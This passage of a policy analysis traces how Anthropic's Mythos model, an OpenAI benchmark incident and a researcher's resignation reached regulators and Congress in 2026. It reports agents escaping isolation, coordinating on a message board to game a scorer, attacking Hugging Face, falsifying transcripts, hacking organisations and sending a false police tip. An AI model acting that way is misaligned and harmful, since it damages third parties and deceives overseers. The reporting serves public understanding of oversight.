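The public learned of the bank meeting from Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) and of the call from a CNBC story, which Reuters summarised the same day in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Vance had championed light regulation of AI but grew more worried after a White House briefing on Mythos, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. So the most senior officials had private information before the announcement could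 spread online, though the leak had already made the outline public.

In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to the model to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before other developers had similar models. Anthropic's most memorable example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

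The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, heard about the model before the launch but couldn't use it. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos while CISA had no access. According to Defense One (2026), CISA gained access only in June, and federal technology chiefs complained privately that the White House's cyber office hadn't briefed them properly on using Mythos. Anthropic had briefed agency technology chiefs on cyberthreats in May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026).

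Congress came later still, with the House committee's staff briefed 16 days after the announcement and its members shown Mythos at work 20 days after that. Some legislators may have known earlier, because Anthropic regularly briefs congressional staff and the head of the NSA briefed Warner and Senator Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee. Several members who most needed the House demonstration missed it. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee were absent, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic's Mythos*. One of those leaders, Delia Ramirez, was to hear about it from staff.

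A live demonstration can make an agent's text log understandable to legislators. An aide said in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026) that members could see how the model reasoned through software flaws, and that this reinforced the urgency of getting such models to government defenders. Much of the discussion, though, was about staying ahead of China and which agencies had access. That week, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the national cyber director asking for wider defensive access, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026).

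In April, a more vivid demonstration to the same committee drew stronger reactions. Members watched someone use models with disabled safety rules to get help planning a school shooting or a bombing. "What I just saw in there... is very scary," Representative August Pfluger told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Andy Ogles said it showed that "AI is advancing so rapidly and Congress is light years behind," but he also noted that most of the material was available off the shelf. If so, the demonstration was better evidence of weak safeguards than of rapid progress, much as the Grok images were evidence of easy access. It is hard to compare these reactions with those to the staff briefings on hacking that week, because the briefings were classified and an aide described them to Axios only in general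 terms.

### Regulators abroad

Outside Washington, financial regulators reacted fastest. The Bank of Canada met the country's large banks on April 10. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that on April 14 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, recalled waking up "last Friday" to the news that Anthropic might have found a way to crack cyber security. That Friday was April 10, three days after the announcement and the day Bloomberg reported the American bank meeting. If Bailey remembered the day correctly, he may have learned of the model from the press.

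Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, which policymakers had expected to focus on the conflict in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey said of the model there, "It reminds us how fast the AI world moves." This is one of the clearest cases of a policymaker changing their sense of AI's speed because of something they couldn't watch.

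British ministers published a warning to businesses, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), on April 15. A month later, Britain's financial authorities said that current models already exceeded a skilled human's hacking ability, at greater speed and lower cost, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026). On July 7, the European Central Bank gave large banks until the end of October to submit plans for defending themselves, the law firm Linklaters (2026) reports.

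Some officials suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, and one administration official told Axios that it was using "fear tactics" to find friends in government (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic did gain from the attention, and Amodei met the White House chief of staff in the week after the announcement. But Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, played down how unusual Mythos was, saying that it was not a "special model" and that other companies would have similar ones within months (Fortune, 2026).

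### How large the advance was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding software flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, because a successful attack needs both and Mythos might not have improved equally at both.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Even the low end of the range for Mythos is a real jump, though the size of the jump is uncertain.

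The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise could reflect a large improvement in AI, but spending on the search for flaws had also risen sharply. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in free use. If an older model with the same budget would have found most of the same flaws, the rise is weak evidence of Mythos's ability.

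A security company, AISLE, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms, after curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models were too, and that its practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

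A legislator who saw only the count of new flaws would therefore have overestimated the advance in one skill, while someone who dismissed Mythos as marketing would have missed the larger advance in the other.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack, beginning on July 11, on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

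Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway and assigned one another parts of the work. This effort led to the attack. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

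The investigators had unusual access, but their account has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could remove non-public information. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined also contained passages that the agents under investigation had successfully falsified, all on a small scale, and such tampering makes hidden capabilities even harder to assess.

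### From the break-in to bills and investigations

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large developers to report incidents and be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to Lieu's official website. The incident led to a bill about as quickly as the Taylor Swift images had, even though it existed almost entirely in text.

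On July 29, advocates followed with an open letter to Congress, published by Public Citizen (2026). Its notes cite newspapers, magazines and a blog by Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works. In early August, Warner and four other Democratic senators pressed the administration about its voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They called the break-in "a dramatic example" of the risks, the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Fifteen state attorneys general had also questioned OpenAI by then, CyberScoop reported.

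According to a House letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Anthropic revealed on July 30 that Claude models had hacked three real organisations, the first in April.

In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over public websites to coordinate their activity. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) demanded an explanation from Altman. His office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) cites the newspaper's reporting. Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation the same week and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP.

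The two senators then wrote jointly to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their own bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their argument that break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do to computer systems. They added that industry-led evaluations were not enough. "Swarms" is a fair word for 700 cooperating agents. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so it also supports their point about evaluations unusually well.

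But they had the idea before the incident. They unveiled the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025, and Hawley was promoting it as "pretty modest" in May, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The bill would require developers to submit the most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. One of the models in the July attack was internal, and the damage occurred while OpenAI was still testing, so a check before release might have come too late. The Kill Switch Act's reporting and shutdown rules fit the incident better.

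The effect of the break-in is also hard to separate from that of an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, which spread widely in the week before the joint letter. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* links Hawley's investigation to both.

More disclosures followed the letter. On September 25, Politico reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed American and Australian government websites, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that day (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In October, Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies.

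Some states acted without waiting for Congress. Lau and colleagues report that in September Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### How accurately the news travelled

Nobody appears to have sampled social media posts about Mythos or the break-in, so we can't say how accurate they were overall. The traceable posts were no less accurate than what the press and officials said.

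On X, people argued over whether Mythos was better than GPT-5.5. In his post *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to criticism of an alarming explainer video and gave 50/50 odds that people had overstated the model's abilities. Epoch AI later found two reasons for the confusion. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and several benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. The doubters may have been right about the version they had in mind, but a short post could easily leave out which version that was.

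The press was sometimes more dramatic. Axios compared the new models to an infinite warehouse of criminals who never sleep. It also repeated the claim that AI had done 80–90% of the work in the Chinese campaign, but left out the caveat about made-up findings that the House chairmen had kept. The Record reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier and others had warned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat.

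Officials made mistakes too. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) dated the release to April 14, a week after it happened. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out", but Anthropic had announced that it didn't plan a general release at all. British authorities described the same test differently. Ministers quoted the AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was more capable at cyberattacks than any other model it had assessed, while Ofcom told operators of essential services that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws.

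The most important early error about the break-in concerned motive. Semafor's report on the Kill Switch Act said the models had wanted the answer sheets, so the first legislative response came before the better account existed. The correction later appeared on social media and in METR's long report. Greenblatt (2026) reproduces the investigators' thread on X, which gives the number of agents on the message board and describes their efforts to trick the scorer. A legislator who read that thread would have understood the incident better than one who read only July's news stories.

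A true headline about the October disclosures could still mislead. One of Anthropic's agents had obtained voter data from a Georgia state website, but the data were already public, and the agent's offence was avoiding the fee.

### Neglect or working channels

There is good evidence that Washington neglected AI-enabled hacking until events forced it to pay attention. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Mythos had made AI the top priority "for a lot of people for whom it hasn't been". CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Most of the state committee reports described earlier didn't mention the subject. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been pending for a year when its sponsors cited the break-in.

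But some officials were paying attention. The British institute could test Mythos soon after the announcement because it had spent years building suitable tests. American officials heard about the model before the public did, and central banks acted within days. None of them needed viral posts to alert them, although some probably relied on newspaper coverage.

These channels depended on companies choosing to disclose what they knew. Speaking about the Mythos release, the legal scholar Jonathan Iwry told Fortune that "the most striking aspect of this situation is how reliant we are" on a few private actors. Anthropic volunteered its warnings about Mythos, and those warnings also advertised its product. It disclosed its own agents' break-ins more than three months after the first one, and its staff demonstrated Mythos to Congress in the meantime. It isn't clear when Anthropic discovered the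 first break-in. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the senators learned of the hijacked websites from a newspaper.

Officials could also act quickly on private information. In June the administration restricted two Anthropic models soon after Amazon told officials that its researchers might have found a way around the safeguards on one of them, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, and few outsiders could have judged.

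The eventual attention didn't lead to binding federal rules. Trump called warnings about AI taking over the world a "hoax" on Truth Social on September 14, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On September 29, Trump and the heads of the leading companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. In mid-October, CISA, the NSA and the government's AI testing centre published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents.

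## A researcher's resignation post reaches Congress

Seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a seven-post thread on X. The thread had no picture, chart or test result, but within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action on AI. No other episode shows a social media post reaching so many legislators so openly. But the thread's effect is hard to measure, because several other alarming stories broke in the same weeks and the midterm elections were eight weeks away.

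### The thread and its reach

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the thread, posted on September 8, 2026, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but trusted nobody else to act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first. Coxon hoped American companies would agree to pace their work, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made this more feasible. He added that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

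Only one of the seven posts was mainly about what AI could do and how fast it was improving. It predicted that superhuman systems would "soon" be able to "hack anything" and said progress was not slowing, but gave no measurements.

The best source for the thread's reach is an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), which says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X counts views, not people. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) put the count at over 150 million by Thursday afternoon, less than two days after Coxon posted. On Sunday, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put it at 169 million, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Nearly nine-tenths of those views had therefore come by Thursday afternoon. This is consistent with X dropping posts from its ranked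 feed after 48 hours, though interest in most news fades about as quickly. Shumer's essay in February had drawn less than half as many views.

Coxon's colleagues backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the timestamps in X's post identification numbers. Almost everyone who read about the resignation on Wednesday could therefore also read that a senior employee agreed with Coxon, so we can't separate the effect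 of his thread from that of the reply.

Some details changed as the story spread. Fortune ran the AP report under a headline saying Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, but *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked there for only four months. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, but paddo summarised it as over 10% "this decade", which has little more than four years left. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well expect the risk to rise over time, which would make the 2030 figure lower.

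Coxon began a round of interviews the same day. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, writes that the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Coxon's warning was also the first about AI to reach Forlini's group chat with reporters who don't cover technology. Forlini suggests it spread further than earlier warnings because people were already anxious about the agent break-ins, data centres and jobs, and because Hubinger agreed so quickly. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them.

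### What members of Congress said

Congress was still on its summer break. At 7 a.m. on Wednesday, 11 hours after Coxon's first post, Representative Anna Paulina Luna wrote on X that Congress needed "to convene a special session on AI". The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Solender reported for Axios that by Friday dozens of members, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action.

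Other lawmakers were calmer. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a special committee on AI, saying it would be "a waste" for their own staff to study AI in depth when a committee could do it for them.

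The lawmaker had just rejected an expert's judgement about AI but didn't want to spend staff time forming a better one.

The public statements don't show how each member heard the news. Luna responded on X, but others may have learned of the thread from an aide, a newsletter or a reporter asking for comment. The count also omits members who said nothing, and even several dozen members are a small minority of the 535 in Congress.

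### Which proposals were new

Members used the occasion to promote their existing bills and suggest new ones. The table lists the main proposals in the order they became public.

| Proposal | Members behind it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of the most powerful models before release | Hawley, Blumenthal | Autumn 2025 |
| A federal law on frontier models | Obernolte, Trahan | June 2026 |
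| Incident reports and a required ability to shut models down | Lieu, Moran | July 2026 |
| *Coxon's thread* | | *September 8* |
| A special session on AI | Luna | September 9 |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar | September 9 |
| A duty of care for AI companies, and power to block unsafe models | Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune | September 10, already in the works |
| A select committee on AI | Gallego | By September 11 |
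| A kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States | Kennedy | By September 16 |
| A committee to study superintelligence | Paul | September 16 |

The most important bill came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Some reports credit Coxon's resignation thread with prompting it. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, said the resignation had largely motivated the bill, citing the news site Semafor's sources. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says the thread united the three senators behind one bill after years of hearings had failed to.

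The dates make it unlikely that Coxon's thread prompted the bill. Semafor's own story, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), appeared less than 33 hours after the first post and described the bill as already "in-the-works." Three senators from two parties rarely agree on the outline of a law that quickly. The thread probably made the senators hurry, or at least made sources more willing to talk about the bill.

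Cruz also had a reason to negotiate that didn't depend on Coxon. The draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and had lost a Senate vote on it by 99 to 1. He could have accepted federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws, without changing his mind about how fast AI was advancing.

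The proposals that were clearly new after September 8 mostly called for members to meet or to study the subject. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further by promising a bill, but Sanders had already argued in February for halting construction of new data centres. It isn't clear when Senator John Kennedy began work on the kill-switch bill. As with the Taylor Swift images and the Hugging Face break-in, the viral post mainly drew attention to plans that legislators or advocates had made earlier.

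### Other causes in the same weeks

The month was so crowded that almost any political event after the first few days could have had several causes.

| September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Coxon posts the thread |
| 9 | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a test |
| 10 | The New York Times reports that Anthropic had halted several efforts by scientists that could have led to biological weapons |
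| 11 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, two months before Hugging Face |
| 12 | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Sam Altman agrees |
| 14 | President Trump calls the warnings a "hoax" |
| 25 | Politico reports that OpenAI's agents accessed government websites, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 | Trump and company leaders sign a safety accord |

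Members who spoke out on September 9 couldn't have been reacting to Amodei's essay or the RubyGems report, which came later. They might have been reacting to the earlier break-ins, but those had been public since July without producing a similar burst of statements. The thread, Hubinger's reply, and the news coverage of both are therefore the best explanation for the first wave.

This reasoning no longer works from September 12 onward. In his essay, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised outside evaluators access from inside Anthropic. Lau and colleagues report that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but didn't make a similar promise. A senator who hadn't taken a departing employee seriously might well listen when the heads of rival companies agreed with much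 of what the employee had said. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", paddo reports, so the thread may have influenced the essay's timing. But Amodei had been warning about AI's dangers for years, and the agent incidents gave him a separate reason to write.

Advocates had also been lobbying Congress for years before the thread, according to The Washington Post, and ControlAI alone had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March. In July, the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* traces concern on the right to earlier sources, including evangelical beliefs about humans as God's creation and the testimony of parents whose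 son died after long conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the Republicans who spoke up in September may have been waiting for an occasion to do so.

AI companies were lobbying too. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that their spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, when they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The jump may not have been a response to the thread, since 70 of the quarter's 92 days had passed by the end of September 8, and a quarterly total doesn't show when the companies spent the money.

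The election gave members another motive to speak. On September 15 the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" with a programme that included Coxon, Sanders, Casar, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Curi (2026) reports in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* that some of the speakers hoped to make AI an issue in the midterms. Speakers also raised many concerns besides extinction. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted protection for children, and the head of a teachers' union wanted politicians to treat safety as equal in importance to innovation. The issue didn't guarantee votes, though, as another speaker, Alex Bores, had just lost a congressional primary in which AI safety was a central theme.

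### What Congress and the White House did

The House had only four working days scheduled before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader AI legislation. Members then went home earlier than planned and weren't due back until after the midterms, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR on September 18 in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*.

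Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 for unanimous consent to advance the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models. A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul did. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Instead, he offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

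Two weeks later a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. These failures are weak evidence of what the Senate as a whole thought, since one objection was enough to stop each bill. But they show that the thread hadn't created the kind of consensus that let the DEFIANCE Act pass the Senate twice without opposition.

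The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks had a better chance, but they ran into trouble within days. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns on X, and the negotiators disagreed over how far the law should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By September 16 the window for passing anything before the election was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Any committee work would now have to wait until the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and Cruz said "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

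Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats were generally more willing to regulate AI, but that both parties were internally divided. For example, Kennedy and Paul, who clashed on the Senate floor, are both Republicans.

Trump disagreed with many of the companies. On September 14 he dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, which set him up for a fight with industry leaders as well as Congress, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Five days later he announced an "AI Force" and promised to appoint a new AI czar. He blamed Democrats for the growing worry about AI and pledged not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth.

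The accord of September 29 was compatible with that pledge, though it looks like a reversal. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI promised internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't give the government the power to block a dangerous model, as the Senate draft would have done. Trump could sign it and still believe the warnings were exaggerated. The news about government websites came only four days before the accord, so it is also a more immediate explanation than a thread three weeks old.

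California's governor signed two AI safety bills on September 9, the day after the thread. The bills set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. The legislature had already passed both, so the timing is not good evidence that Coxon influenced them.

The companies' warnings hadn't made their leaders popular in Washington. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by late October, officials saw these leaders as a "monumental political liability".

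### The dispute over who was behind the warnings

On September 24, the technology publication Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. One unnamed source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate, to coincide with Coxon's announcement.

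Coxon had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he told Axios he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. In the thread, Coxon wrote that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt". Giving up the options is evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't show who arranged the interviews.

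Both accounts could be true if the firm began helping only after Coxon denied having help. The claim about Soares is harder to reconcile with Coxon's denial, because it implies that someone at the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it comes from one anonymous person. If the report is right, Coxon misled people about his independence, and professionals generated part of the attention that members of Congress saw. The firm's help would explain the number of interviews better than the views on X, which passed 100 million overnight.

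Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, looked at the money behind the wider movement and reported that allies of Anthropic back several of the organisations that issue such warnings. These groups may therefore be less independent of the company than they seem to legislators. The same caution applies to the industry's political groups, one of which began with more than $100 million.

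Critics on the left and right also argued that regulation would suit the leading companies. Some told Hallas (2026, *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*) that the safety campaign was designed to sideline American companies that favour open models. Wimbish and Dayen (2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*) warned in The American Prospect that "mass panic" was the worst setting for making policy, and that Congress could use existing laws. They saw the companies' plan to coordinate a slowdown as the beginning of a cartel, and suspected that the real motive was financial because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money so quickly. Four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law with a similar complaint.

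This argument applies better to Amodei's essay than to Coxon's thread. A coordinated slowdown could let the leading companies save money and keep their position, and Amodei runs one of them. Coxon had left the industry and attacked both of his former employers. A temporary ban on better models would preserve the leading companies' advantage over smaller rivals, but it would also stop them from selling the improved products their investors expect. A policy can also be justified even if it benefits a company.

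### What an insider's word can show

The simplest objection was that the thread contained no new evidence. Within five hours the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". Forlini agreed that Coxon had offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no legislation, which left the public and regulators with little to act on. The last point is slightly unfair, because Coxon did mention pacing agreements and a temporary ban, but the rest of the criticism is accurate. A legislator who had read METR's chart or the reports on the July break-ins would have learned nothing new about AI's capabilities from the thread.

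Coxon's defenders can answer that the thread was instead evidence of what AI developers believe. Politicians often wonder whether companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products sound powerful. Coxon said that executives expressed more fear in private than in public, and he gave up valuable options to say so. Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, then confirmed the fear under their own names while still working there. Stanciuc points out that Hubinger's statement was neither a leak nor the complaint of a disgruntled former employee.

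This is good evidence that some senior people at Anthropic are afraid. It is weaker evidence of how common the fear is, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to reply, and nobody surveyed the staff. Coxon had also been at Anthropic for only four months, so he had little time to learn what its executives thought, though he had known OpenAI for much longer.

Even a widespread belief among developers doesn't establish that the danger is real. Developers know more than outsiders about how quickly their models are improving, so their opinions on that deserve some weight. But nobody has direct experience to draw on when judging whether a superintelligent system would kill people. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that combines both questions. Someone could reach it by being nearly certain of superintelligence within ten years and fairly hopeful about controlling it, or by thinking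 it unlikely to arrive so soon but almost certainly fatal if it did.

### Speed or danger

Most of the legislators quoted that week talked about danger. Sanders spoke of a threat to humanity, and Representative Johnny Olszewski said Congress should "act with urgency". Olszewski was calling for faster legislation, which a member could do without any opinion on when superintelligence might arrive. Representative Greg Landsman found the case for regulating AI "so straightforward", partly because even the industry wanted regulation, and that argument didn't require a view on the pace of progress either.

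Kennedy came closest to discussing speed. He warned that self-improving AI could, in the worst case, escape effective human control. He described how progress might accelerate but didn't say when. The anonymous committee leader rejected the "extreme predictions" as a whole, so we can't tell whether the leader doubted the timing or the danger.

The proposed kill switch is sensible whether dangerous systems are two years away or twenty, but the pause that Sanders and Casar wanted makes much more sense if those systems are close. Sanders had already cited METR's doubling time in February. His case suggests that the thread reinforced a belief some members already held about the speed of AI progress. It gave other members a strong reason to worry but no way to judge the pace.

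Many Democrats planned to take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. Representative Joe Morelle called it "one of our top priorities in the next Congress". They couldn't schedule votes while Republicans controlled both chambers, so their waiting doesn't prove they doubted Coxon's timetable. But at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, AI agents would be able to complete tasks about twice as long on the new Congress's first day as when Morelle spoke.

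## Studies of whether politicians follow attention online

Too much reached Congress in September 2026 for anyone to isolate the effect of one thread. Political scientists have tried to address this problem by tracking many subjects over hundreds of days to see whose attention tends to shift first. Others have run experiments that randomly assign what officials see. Little of this work is about AI, and most of the data on Congress are old.

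### How researchers test who moves first

Researchers usually calculate what share of legislators' posts concern a subject each day, and do the same for the public. They then forecast legislators' attention twice, first from legislators' own past attention and then from that plus the public's past attention. If adding the public's attention makes the forecasts more accurate, the public "leads". Researchers run this test in both directions at once with a statistical model called a vector autoregression.

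The simplest version looks back only one day. Let *L* and *P* be the shares of legislators' and the public's posts that are about AI, in percentage points above the normal level, and suppose the data fit this equation:

$$L_t = 0.5\,L_{t-1} + 0.2\,P_{t-1}$$

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Day | Public | Legislators | Forecast from legislators' past alone | Forecast that adds the public's past |
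|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The first forecast is wrong on days 2 and 5, just after the public's attention jumped, while the second is right every time. Legislators' extra attention after the first jump (2, then 1, then 0.5 and so on) adds up to 4 points. Studies usually report a cumulative figure like this.

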